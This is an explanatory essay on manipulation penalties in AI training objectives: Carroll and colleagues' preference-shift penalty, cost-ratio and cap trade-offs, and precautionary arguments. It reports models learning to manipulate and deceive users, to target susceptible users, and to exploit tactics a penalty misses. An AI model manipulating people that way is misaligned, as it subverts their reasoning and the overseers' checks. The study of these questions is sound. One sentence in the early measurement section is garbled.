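# How strongly to penalise AI manipulation when the penalty also blocks legitimate change

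## Manipulation penalties and the two ways they go wrong

A manipulation penalty is a term in an AI system's training objective, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. It lowers the score when the system changes people in ways its designers have not marked as safe. The penalty strength is the term's weight relative to the system's other goals. A light penalty leaves some manipulation in place, while a heavy one also discourages the system from teaching, advising or helping people who would welcome it. Researchers have worked out one such penalty in detail for recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees next, but the same problem arises with chatbots and personal assistants.

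*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, which includes refusing any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must go against either what Alice wants now or what she asked for earlier. This choice is already difficult, even though the assistant has so far done nothing to cause her change of mind.

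In the second half of the example, developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is content, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified and call it manipulation. The training score is high either way, because the assistant can satisfy Alice's wants by giving her what she wants or by changing her wants into something easier to satisfy. Whenever people's reactions affect the score and the system can alter those reactions, it can score well by altering them, and preventing that requires a rule about changing people.

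Language models have learned to manipulate users in experiments. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which models trained to collect "thumbs up" ratings from users developed extreme forms of strategic manipulation and deception. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a paper on training chatbots to be empathetic, summarises a 2025 finding by Williams and colleagues that models trained on user feedback learn to target susceptible users when they can see the users' traits. The paper reports a similar pattern in its own experiments.

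A ban on changing people at all would be the simplest rule, but a bad one. Alice asked for help in changing, and if the assistant teaches her to cook and she comes to like vegetables, she has no reason to resent that change.

### What counts as manipulation

Influence is any effect of an AI system on a person's preferences, beliefs or choices, good or bad. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts the person's ability to reason and decide. Legitimate change is a change in preferences or beliefs that happens in a way the person has no good reason to object to, such as through evidence or through help they requested.

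Saying that a system influenced someone requires a comparison, since Alice might have drifted back to fast food without any assistant. The baseline is the course a person's preferences are assumed to take without the system's influence. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare the real system with a version that always does nothing. They say the real system influences a person if it makes some course of preferences more or less probable than the do-nothing version would. This definition covers both welcome and unwelcome influence.

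*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It also separates process harm, which lies in how the system bypassed or countered the person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which lies in what happened to them afterwards.

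A legitimate process can lead to a harmful outcome. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an AI system uses good arguments to persuade someone to adopt a healthier diet, and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. Whether manipulation can be beneficial is more contentious. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people stick with whatever the form already has ticked. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation harms them whatever good comes of it.

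El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to target process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Counting calories may bring one user to a healthy weight and push an underweight user further into danger. Recent experiments measure both sides separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants, uses *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026)

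The study uses the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and the change in participants' beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group that read static information cards, as a proxy for outcome harm. The second proxy is a flawed measure of manipulation because good reasons change beliefs too.

People who study manipulation disagree about where it begins. Many accounts define it as hidden influence, on the view that people cannot resist or consent to influence they do not notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, because the target can often see what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, opens with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons. He might instead exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, or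 charm her into wanting to please him. Exaggeration looks like a clear case of manipulation, but charm is much harder to classify, and a strict definition would include plenty of ordinary friendliness.

Intent does not reliably separate manipulation from legitimate influence either. Carroll and colleagues (2023) review four candidate ingredients of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with defining it by any of them. Deliberately shaping people's preferences can also be legitimate. Kanwal and Tran note in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that schools deliberately cultivate tolerance and civic participation, and that public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as a legitimate target. A single conversation can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise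 while shaming the client about their body, and they concede that the line between the two is "hard to sustain in practice".

A training objective requires a number, but nobody has a formula for how manipulative an action is, so designers have to penalise something they can compute instead.

### How the penalty works

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use a three-stage method to compute how far a recommender moves people's preferences away from a course that the designers trust.

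The first is prediction. The designers train a model to predict users' next choices from records of what an existing recommender showed them and what they chose. These records do not include preferences, so the method assumes a known rule connecting preferences to choices, under which people more often pick items that suit them. The model uses this rule to infer the preferences that would explain the behaviour. To test a new recommender, the designers let it choose a list of items, have the model simulate the user's pick, add that pick to the history and repeat. This gives them a rough estimate of how the recommender would change users' preferences before any real person uses it.

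Errors at this stage carry through to the penalty. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) describes the underlying problem: when a system learns repeatedly from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned something about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in a certain way.

Designers then choose "safe shifts", the paths that preferences could take over time that they somewhat trust. Carroll and colleagues use two. One keeps the person's initial preferences fixed, which they call a very crude proposal. The other is the "natural" shift, which is how preferences would change if the person received random recommendations. Ideally, this baseline would follow someone who could see and absorb all the available content unaided. No data on such people exist, but random recommendations at least remove the recommender's power to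 steer.

Both baselines have known defects. A fixed baseline counts too many changes as suspect, since people change without being manipulated, and a news service that updates a reader's beliefs usually helps the reader. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that optimises for the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would have come to question them later. The natural baseline allows for such growth, but it excludes any improvement beyond what people would have reached without the system, which is often the reason for using a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

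In the last stage, the designers turn departures from the baselines into a cost. Write $u_t$ for the person's preferences at time $t$ and $x_t$ for the item they choose, both as lists of numbers. The engagement from the item is $x_t^{T}u_t$, which is large when the item matches the preferences. The distance between the actual course of preferences and a safe one is then

$$D(u, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T}u_t - x_t^{T}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

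In words: how much less engaging would these same items have been if the person's preferences had followed the safe course? The full objective is engagement minus a weighted distance from each baseline:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T}u_t\right] - \nu_1 D(u, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u, u^{\text{rnd}}).$$

Here $u_0$ stands for the initial preferences, $u^{\text{rnd}}$ for the preferences under random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ for the penalty strengths. Because each distance contains the engagement term, the objective simplifies, up to a constant factor, to the version that Carroll and colleagues use in training:

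$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{T}u_t + \nu_1' \, x_t^{T}u_0 + \nu_2' \, x_t^{T}u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

The system is now rewarded for items that suit the person as they are, as they were at the start, and as they would have become under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weight these three terms equally in their experiments, which corresponds to a penalty of one third on each distance. If the two original penalties added up to one, the objective would no longer include engagement under the person's current preferences.

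Whether a change in preferences is manipulation depends on how it came about, but the penalty measures only where preferences end up, so it penalises a shift caused by a good argument as much as an identical shift caused by a trick. It misses other shifts entirely, because the distance counts preferences only as they bear on the items the person actually chose. A recommender that showed only cooking videos and left its users hostile to news would incur no penalty for that hostility.

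Suppose that designers applied the same formula to Alice's assistant and measured her tastes in food, and that she would have gone on liking burgers without the assistant. The formula would penalise an assistant that taught her to enjoy vegetables, because her baseline self would not have enjoyed those meals, but would barely penalise one that soothed her worries and kept the burgers coming. Measuring her wish to be healthy would give a better answer, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" describe momentary behaviour and are not well suited to capturing long-term preferences.

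### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because real people's preferences can't be observed directly. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with users initially clustered around 130 degrees. Users were more predictable in some regions of the circle than in others, and predictable users produced more engagement. Users also drifted towards preferences that they expected future recommendations to satisfy. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to raise its total score over many steps, pushed the users into one high-engagement region. With random recommendations, they drifted the other way.

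The main comparison used "oracle" training, in which the recommender learned directly from the simulated users and the researchers knew the users' true preferences. The penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower engagement", though a company that sells advertising might not consider it slight. The penalty also raised the score under initial preferences from -0.08 to 6.21 and the score under natural preferences from -1.09 to 4.57.

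The penalised system's items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their preferences at the time (5.28). By the paper's measure, the distance from the initial baseline had fallen below zero. That may be harmless in a simulation, but in Alice's kitchen it would resemble an assistant that kept catering to preferences she no longer had.

A second test replaced the true user dynamics with the learned model, as any real deployment would have to. The penalised recommender still had a much higher combined score, 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it put the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than double the true value, which made that recommender look much safer than it was.

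These results show that a penalty can keep a recommender close to a chosen baseline, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents manipulation. The penalised system was trained to maximise the same three terms, with the same weights, that make up the combined score, so a higher score mostly confirms that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues judged the unpenalised shifts undesirable from their pattern, in an environment they had designed so that a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They did not label any shift as manipulative or legitimate, so it is impossible to tell how much manipulation the penalty missed or how much legitimate change it blocked. They also report no results at other weights, so it is unclear how a stronger or weaker penalty would affect either error.

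Carroll and colleagues acknowledge one of the two errors. No list of safe shifts will be complete, they write, so the method will "conservatively penalize policies that might in reality be safe". How much this matters depends on how the distance is used. They also propose it as a warning flag, so that designers can examine a recommender more closely before release, and there a false alarm leads only to some extra investigation. When the distance is part of a training objective, nobody checks whether the penalised behaviour was safe, so the system learns to avoid it and the person who would have welcomed the change never finds out that it was available.

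Each opportunity to influence someone has four possible results. A stronger penalty tends to move cases from the bottom row of the table to the top row in both columns, so it blocks more manipulation but also more legitimate change. Choosing a strength therefore means deciding how many blocked legitimate changes are as bad as one missed manipulation.

| | The influence would be manipulation | The influence would be legitimate change |
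|---|---|---|
| **The penalty deters it** | Manipulation deterred: the assistant does not soothe Alice out of her health worries | Legitimate change blocked: the assistant does not teach Alice to enjoy healthier food |
| **The penalty does not deter it** | Manipulation missed: Alice loses her worries and eats badly | Legitimate change allowed: Alice learns to enjoy healthier food, as she asked |

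## Penalty strength as a price on two kinds of error

Designers rarely know for certain whether a particular influence would be manipulation. Let $p$ be the probability that it would. If the system goes ahead, the expected cost is $p$ times the cost of a missed manipulation, $C_{\text{miss}}$. If the penalty stops it, the expected cost is $1-p$ times the cost of a blocked legitimate change, $C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

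$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \, C_{\text{block}}.$$

The cost ratio, $r = C_{\text{miss}}/C_{\text{block}}$, is the number of blocked legitimate changes that are as bad as one missed manipulation. Dividing both sides by $C_{\text{block}}$ and rearranging gives the threshold

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If missing a case of manipulation is as bad as blocking a legitimate change, $r$ is 1 and designers should block any influence that is more likely than not to be manipulation. If one missed case is as bad as 20 blocked legitimate changes, they should block any influence with more than about a 4.8 per cent chance of being manipulation, which includes some that are up to 95 per cent likely to be legitimate.

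Banks make similarly harsh decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and points out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. The costs don't have to be money; he also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so designers only need to say how bad manipulation is relative to a blocked change, not how bad it is in absolute terms.

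Both costs need to be measured from the same starting point, and Elkan warns that people often get this wrong when one of them is a missed opportunity. Suppose a cooking lesson is worth 1 to Alice and a manipulation costs her 20. Someone who counts a gain of 1 when the assistant gives the lesson and also a loss of 1 when the penalty prevents it has counted the lesson twice. This raises the threshold from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad manipulation is.

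### Three penalties compared

An invented example shows how the cost ratio determines the choice of penalty. An assistant has 10,000 opportunities to influence people. Of these, 200 (2 per cent) would be manipulation and 9,800 would be legitimate change. A weak penalty misses 60 per cent of the manipulation and blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate change. A medium one misses 30 per cent and blocks 5 per cent, and a strong one misses 10 per cent and blocks 20 per cent. The total costs below count each blocked legitimate change as one unit.

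| | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed manipulations | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Blocked legitimate changes | 98 | 490 | 1,960 |
| Total cost if $r = 1$ | 218 | 550 | 1,980 |
| Total cost if $r = 5$ | 698 | 790 | 2,060 |
| Total cost if $r = 20$ | 2,498 | 1,690 | 2,360 |
| Total cost if $r = 50$ | 6,098 | 3,490 | 2,960 |

Moving from the weak penalty to the medium one prevents 60 more manipulations and blocks 392 more legitimate changes, or about 6.5 for each manipulation prevented. Moving from medium to strong prevents another 40 manipulations and blocks another 1,470 legitimate changes, or about 36.8 for each manipulation prevented. The weak penalty is therefore the best of the three when $r$ is below about 6.5, the medium one when $r$ is between about 6.5 and 36.8, and the strong one when $r$ is above about 36.8. At $r = 20$, for example, a debate over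 only the weak and strong penalties would leave out the best option.

These boundaries follow from the threshold rule. If the strong penalty deters everything that the medium one deters, it deters another 1,510 influences, of which 40 (about 2.6 per cent) are manipulation. Blocking these additional influences is worthwhile only if the threshold is below 2.6 per cent, which again requires $r$ above about 36.8. Both boundaries would be higher if the base rate of manipulation were lower than assumed.

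The same calculation applies to the two extremes. With no penalty, the assistant carries out all 200 manipulations and blocks no legitimate changes, which does the least total harm if $r$ is below about 1.2. A complete ban on influence prevents the 20 manipulations that the strong penalty misses, but also blocks the 7,840 legitimate changes that the strong penalty allows. The ban is better than the strong penalty only if one manipulation is worse than 392 blocked changes.

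### Why a penalty works differently from a filter

The threshold rule describes a filter that would estimate the probability that each influence is manipulation and block it if the estimate is too high. For such systems, Elkan recommends training a classifier to estimate the probabilities from the data as they stand, then applying the costs when making each decision. If people later settle on a different cost ratio, the designers can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

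A penalty in a training objective involves no such estimate. The system learns to influence people whenever it gains more from doing so than it loses to the penalty, so the manipulation it gains most from is the hardest to deter.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in their 2024 paper that makes this easy to calculate. An AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want that now, so the first step of influence earns the system a reward of -100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist he wants more of the same, and each further step earns 100. Over $H$ steps the system collects

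$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

The alternative is to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues describe a second example as mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's, and in that one doing nothing earns 10 a step. If Bob's inaction is worth the same, the system's net gain from influencing him is

$$100(H-2) - 10H = 90H - 200.$$

The system's gain from changing Bob's preferences is 700 over 10 steps and 1,600 over 20. If the designers add a single penalty of 1,000 for making the change, it deters the system over 10 steps. From 14 steps onwards, the gain exceeds 1,000 and the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A larger one-off penalty only postpones this, because the gain keeps growing with time and eventually exceeds it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple settings where the change is irreversible, a system that maximises people's satisfaction at each moment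 will have an incentive to influence them if the period is long enough and the influence raises the average reward per step.

A penalty for every step that Bob spends in the influenced state works much better. At 100 a step, it cancels everything the system earns from him after the first step, so influencing him is never worthwhile, however long the interaction lasts. Even 90 a step would be enough, because the system would then earn 10 a step from an influenced Bob, the same as from leaving him alone, and would still have lost the initial 100. At 89 a step, influencing him becomes worthwhile again after 111 steps.

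The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 is of this second kind, because it adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. If we treat Bob's rewards as engagement, each step in the influenced state adds 200 to the distance, because the conspiracy content is worth 100 to the influenced Bob and -100 to Bob as he would have been. At a penalty strength of 0.45, that makes the penalty 90 per step. Bob would not have changed without the system's influence, so his two baselines are identical. The simulation gives each baseline a strength of one third, so together they give a strength of two thirds, which is enough for the system to leave him alone.

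A penalty applied at every step, though, grows with how long a change lasts. If Alice learns to enjoy vegetables, the penalty keeps accumulating for the years she goes on enjoying them, while a sales trick that makes her want something for an afternoon incurs almost none. Good teaching is supposed to have lasting effects, so this kind of penalty is largest for some of the changes that people have most reason to want.

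Shortening the period over which the system plans also works in Bob's case, because influencing him doesn't increase the system's total reward over one or two steps. But Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample in which a recommender can show clickbait, which brings more immediate reward but disillusions users with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

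Another example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged, so the first nudge earns -100, but exercise energises her and each later nudge earns 100. Any penalty based on these numbers that stops the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist also stops the trainer from getting Diana off the sofa. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that nudging her is clearly right, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. Still, many people would judge the two cases differently, and no penalty strength can block one and allow the other, because the system's gains and the size of the change are the same in both.

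The trade-off can be worse than that when manipulation earns the assistant more points than legitimate change does. Suppose Alice's assistant would gain 5 points from teaching her to cook and 50 from soothing away her worries about her health, and both changes count as equally large under the penalty. Raising the penalty for each from 0 to 20 blocks the cooking lessons, which are legitimate, but not the soothing, which is manipulation. No penalty level would block only the soothing. The invented table above is optimistic in this respect, because each stronger penalty in it catches more manipulation.

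So the penalty strength and the cost ratio are different quantities. The strength converts a change in someone's preferences into points in the system's training score, whereas the cost ratio compares two kinds of harm to people. A designer who believes $r$ is 20 can't just set the strength to 20. They would have to train the system at several strengths, measure how much manipulation each one misses and how much legitimate change it blocks, and use $r$ to choose between them. Measuring these requires cases that people have already labelled as manipulation or legitimate change.

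### A price, a cap or a ban

People who refuse to say how many blocked lessons are as bad as one manipulation could instead set a maximum share of manipulation that the penalty may miss, then block as little legitimate change as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, compare it with cost-sensitive learning, which requires someone to decide how heavily to weight each kind of error. They illustrate the Neyman-Pearson approach with medical diagnosis, where sending an ill person home untreated is worse than misdiagnosing a healthy one.

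Write $M$ for the share of manipulation that the penalty misses, $B$ for the share of legitimate change that it blocks and $\alpha$ for the cap. The problem is then

$$\text{minimise } B \quad \text{subject to } M \le \alpha.$$

*How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the same problem for classifiers in general, with a fixed cap on the rate of the more serious error. Of the three invented penalties, the designers would choose the medium one under a cap of 30 per cent and the strong one under a cap of 10 per cent.

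The costs are still there, however. Tian and Feng use a standard technique, the Lagrangian, to turn the cap into a charge of $\lambda$ for each unit of missed manipulation:

$$\text{minimise } B + \lambda (M - \alpha).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the extra share of legitimate change that designers must block to reduce the missed share of manipulation by one unit. To convert it into a cost ratio, let $b$ be the base rate. The average cost per influence, again in units of one blocked change, is $r b M + (1-b) B$. Dividing by $1-b$ and comparing the result with the line above gives

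$$r = \lambda \, \frac{1-b}{b}.$$

At a base rate of 2 per cent, $r$ is 49 times $\lambda$. Moving from the medium to the strong penalty raises the blocked share by 15 percentage points and lowers the missed share by 20, so $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $r$ is 36.75, the boundary found earlier. A committee that caps missed manipulation at 10 per cent is therefore acting as if one missed manipulation were at least as bad as about 37 blocked changes. If the committee finds that number absurd, it has a reason to reconsider the cap.

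Tian and Feng note that setting a cap and setting a price are equivalent under a condition called strong duality, which holds in many cases but not all. It can fail when designers have only a few penalties to choose from. Suppose that a fourth penalty misses 25 per cent of manipulation and blocks 18 per cent of legitimate change. If missed manipulation were capped at 25 per cent, the designers would choose this penalty because it blocks slightly less legitimate change than the strong one. But it does less total harm than the medium penalty only if $r$ is above about 127, and less than the strong one only if $r$ is below about 6.5. No value of $r$ satisfies both conditions, so designers who weighed the two harms consistently would not choose it.

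A cap on missed manipulation and a fixed penalty also behave differently when the system changes. Suppose Bob's system starts planning 20 steps ahead instead of 10. Designers who fixed a one-off penalty of 1,000 will now miss manipulation that it used to deter, while designers who committed to a cap will have to raise the penalty until the system is back under the cap. To do so, they need to know how much manipulation they are missing, which they can only estimate. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) makes the general point that true error rates are unknown when a classifier learns from data, so the best one can hope for is to stay under the cap with high probability.

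Another kind of cap limits the amount of influence rather than the error rates. Kanwal and Tran propose "bounded influence", which limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in total and in any one step. If the preferences are hidden, designers can compare the choices that people would make in a fixed situation. A hard limit has a clear advantage over a penalty because no gain, however large, can justify exceeding it. But it doesn't guarantee anything about how much manipulation will get through. A small push at the right moment can be manipulative, and a long course of cooking lessons could exceed the limit even though Alice asked for every lesson.

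Another option is to limit how many people a system can affect. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who wants medical recommendations from an AI system but can't tell whether it is trying to help or to do harm. The designer can choose how much patient information to provide. In one example, 25 per cent of patients need a treatment, and the designer gives the AI only enough information to separate 1 per cent of patients from the rest. A malicious AI could then cause at most 1 per cent of patients to be treated wrongly, but a helpful one could improve the treatment of very few. Letting the AI affect more people increases both the good and the harm it could do.

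Fudenberg and Liang find that this trade-off is a straight line when it is fairly clear for each group of patients whether most of them need the treatment. The designer gives up worst-case safety for best-case benefit at a constant rate, which depends on the value of a correct treatment and the harm of an unnecessary one. A designer who gives fixed weights to worst-case harm and lost benefit will therefore choose one end of the line, giving the AI either full information or none, except at the one weighting where every point is equally good. A designer who caps the worst-case harm would generally choose a point in between. So the choice between weighting the harm and capping it can affect the kind of policy that results, even when both designers agree about the stakes. Fudenberg and Liang's model concerns false medical advice, not manipulation penalties, but the same would hold wherever each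 extra unit of safety requires giving up the same amount of benefit.

A ban removes the trade-off. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider a system that may satisfy people's wants in any way, as long as their preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues also try a softer rule, which permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after any possible change, would rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction. For Bob and Diana, this again permits only inaction. They suggest that if a system can take no actions that everyone would consider good, designers should ask whether to build it at all.

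Even the softer ban can allow questionable influence. In one deliberately simple and, by the paper's own account, rather implausible example, a man drinks less water than he wants to, and an AI system can make him drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The unanimity rule selects a policy that does this, a result Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess. If manipulation is defined by how the system brings about a change, frightening someone into drinking more water is at least suspect, however many of his possible selves approve of the outcome.

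### What a single cost ratio leaves out

Some manipulations are worse than others, though the discussion so far has treated them all as equally bad. Talking someone into a slightly more expensive sandwich is much less serious than talking them out of medical treatment. Blocked changes also vary in importance, from a missed film recommendation to missed help with an addiction.

In Elkan's bank example, the right threshold for refusing a payment depends on its size. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a genuine one costs it $20, while approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount and approving a genuine one earns 2 per cent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40 per cent, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4 per cent. A single threshold for all payments would be too strict for small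 ones or too lenient for large ones. Tian and Feng's method is a partial remedy because it allows separate caps for different classes of error. Designers could set a tighter cap for the manipulation they consider most serious, although some combinations of caps are impossible to satisfy at once.

An average can also mislead when designers compare penalties. The benefit of moving from the medium to the strong penalty depends on how harmful the 40 manipulations that only the strong one prevents are. If they are twice as harmful as the average manipulation, the strong penalty becomes worthwhile at an $r$ of about 18.4, half the earlier figure. If they are mostly trivial, it may never be worthwhile. All three penalties miss another 20 manipulations, so these don't affect the choice between them. These 20 are likely to be the most profitable, and if they are also the most harmful, all three penalties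 may fail to prevent most of the harm. Designers would then have to reduce it another way, such as by changing what the system earns from influencing people.

The total number of errors doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The weak penalty's 120 missed manipulations could affect 120 people once each or 6 people 20 times each. Repeated manipulation of a few people is a realistic worry, since models trained on user feedback have learned to single out susceptible users. The harm from blocked changes may be just as uneven. When an assistant stops teaching, someone with no other source of help may lose much more than someone with a private tutor. The company that runs the system, meanwhile, may profit from manipulation without suffering any of these harms.

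A more basic objection is that some wrongs shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all. If manipulating Bob violates his rights, it seems beside the point that the policy which allowed it also gave 37 other people useful cooking lessons. Nobody asked Bob whether he would accept the harm so that they could benefit. On this view, raising $r$ doesn't help, because even a very large ratio implies that enough lessons would make up for what happened to him.

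Defenders of the pricing approach can reply that every available policy trades one kind of error against the other. Any penalty short of a ban will miss some manipulation, and a ban denies help to people who asked for it and who may feel that they have rights too. The trade-off is unavoidable, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. A city that declines to double its police budget to prevent one more burglary has not decided that the burglary is acceptable. It still owes the victim an investigation and perhaps compensation. Similarly, a designer can use the cost ratio to choose between imperfect penalties while holding that each person the system manipulates has been wronged and is owed a remedy. The objection has more force against a designer who knows that the system will manipulate a particular group of people and accepts this because others benefit.

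## The precautionary case for a strong penalty

People who favour a strong penalty can argue that missed manipulation is harder to notice and undo than blocked legitimate change, so designers who are unsure should lean towards blocking. They don't have to believe that every act of manipulation is terrible. Four separate arguments lead to this conclusion, though they support different kinds of strictness.

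### Why missed manipulation may be the worse error

Manipulation can damage the judgement a person needs to notice it. If designers ask Alice whether anything went wrong after the assistant has soothed her, the assistant has already changed her answer. Carroll and colleagues (2024) see a similar weakness in the standard way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. The model can get a higher rating by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the reader or hiding information. Collecting new ratings later may not help, since people whom the system has changed may ask it to keep behaving the same way.

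However, good teaching also changes the standards by which people judge it. Someone who has learned to enjoy opera values the lessons more than she would have beforehand, and nobody concludes that her teacher manipulated her. Approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence that an influence was legitimate, but the change in standards doesn't show that the influence was manipulative. Designers can also address this problem without a stronger penalty, for example by asking people in advance which changes they would welcome.

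The second argument concerns scale. Suppose a million people each have a human adviser, and 2 per cent of the advisers manipulate their clients. About 20,000 clients are manipulated, and the other 980,000 could notice. Now suppose they all use the same AI system instead, which has a 2 per cent chance of manipulating everyone. The expected number of victims is still 20,000, but if the system does manipulate people, nobody is left unaffected to raise the alarm. Carroll and colleagues mention scale only in passing. They use "reward lock-in" for a system that keeps one person's preferences unnaturally fixed, and note that this could overlap with the lock-in of a whole society's values if the system were pervasive and people used it for long enough.

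Scale multiplies the harm of blocking legitimate changes as well as the harm of manipulation. A penalty that wrongly stops a widely used assistant from discussing contraception denies that help to millions of people. Scale justifies a stricter penalty only if the harm of manipulation grows faster than the number of victims, perhaps because people who would normally correct one another have all moved in the same direction. Releasing a system to a small group first would reduce the danger without blocking anything permanently.

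A third reason for caution is that a system trained for reward tends to find whatever the penalty misses. Suppose that the penalty overlooks each manipulative tactic with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, and that the system can try 500 tactics. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Halving the penalty's miss rate only reduces this to about 92 per cent. To bring it below 5 per cent, the penalty would have to miss no more than about one tactic in 10,000. Auditors who checked tactics at random would report that the original penalty catches 99 per cent of them, even if the trained system relied almost entirely on one it misses.

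Giving the penalty more weight doesn't deter tactics that it fails to cover. A penalty of zero is still zero when multiplied by ten, and the uncovered tactics become more attractive relative to the covered ones. Penalising every change that designers haven't marked as safe closes more loopholes than penalising only the tactics they recognise, but it also blocks more legitimate change.

The argument from irreversibility is more directly about how strong the penalty should be. Designers can relax a strict penalty later, but people whom a system has changed may not change back. Suppose a new technique would harm each user by 1 unit a year for 20 years if it is manipulative, or benefit them by the same amount if it is legitimate, and designers don't know which it is. Designers who had to decide once and for all would risk a loss of 20 units per user whether they allowed the technique or blocked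 it, so they would block it only if it were more likely than not to be manipulative.

Now suppose that they will learn the answer in a year and can lift the block then. Blocking a legitimate technique costs a year's benefit, but allowing a manipulative one still costs its first users 20 years of harm. With $p$ as the probability of manipulation, designers should now block the technique when

$$20p > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

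This is the threshold for a cost ratio of 20, even though a year of manipulation in this example is no worse than a year of lost benefit. The ratio is that high only because designers can reverse an overly strong penalty but not the effects of manipulation. If those effects wore off within a year, the threshold would return to 50 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on how long induced changes last. It also depends on designers learning something during the year, which they won't do if nobody uses the technique, so a temporary block needs trials alongside it. Somebody then has to lift the block, and a company that fears lawsuits over manipulation more than complaints about missing lessons may never lift it. Later help also can't always make up for the delay, since a teenager with an eating disorder, for example, may not be able to wait a year.

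A strict rule can itself cause lock-in. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that optimises for the initial preferences of a person who already believes in conspiracy theories. The system keeps showing him conspiracy content and draws him back in if he starts to lose interest.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Many environmental policymakers appeal to the precautionary principle when deciding how to act on threats they don't fully understand. The principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a standard example of a weak one, tells states not to treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists haven't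 fully established some of the causes, and it doesn't require the measures to be cost-effective.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma that critics pose for the principle. If the principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat, it is true but trivial. If it requires precautions against every plausible and serious hazard, it is incoherent, because precautions can be hazardous too.

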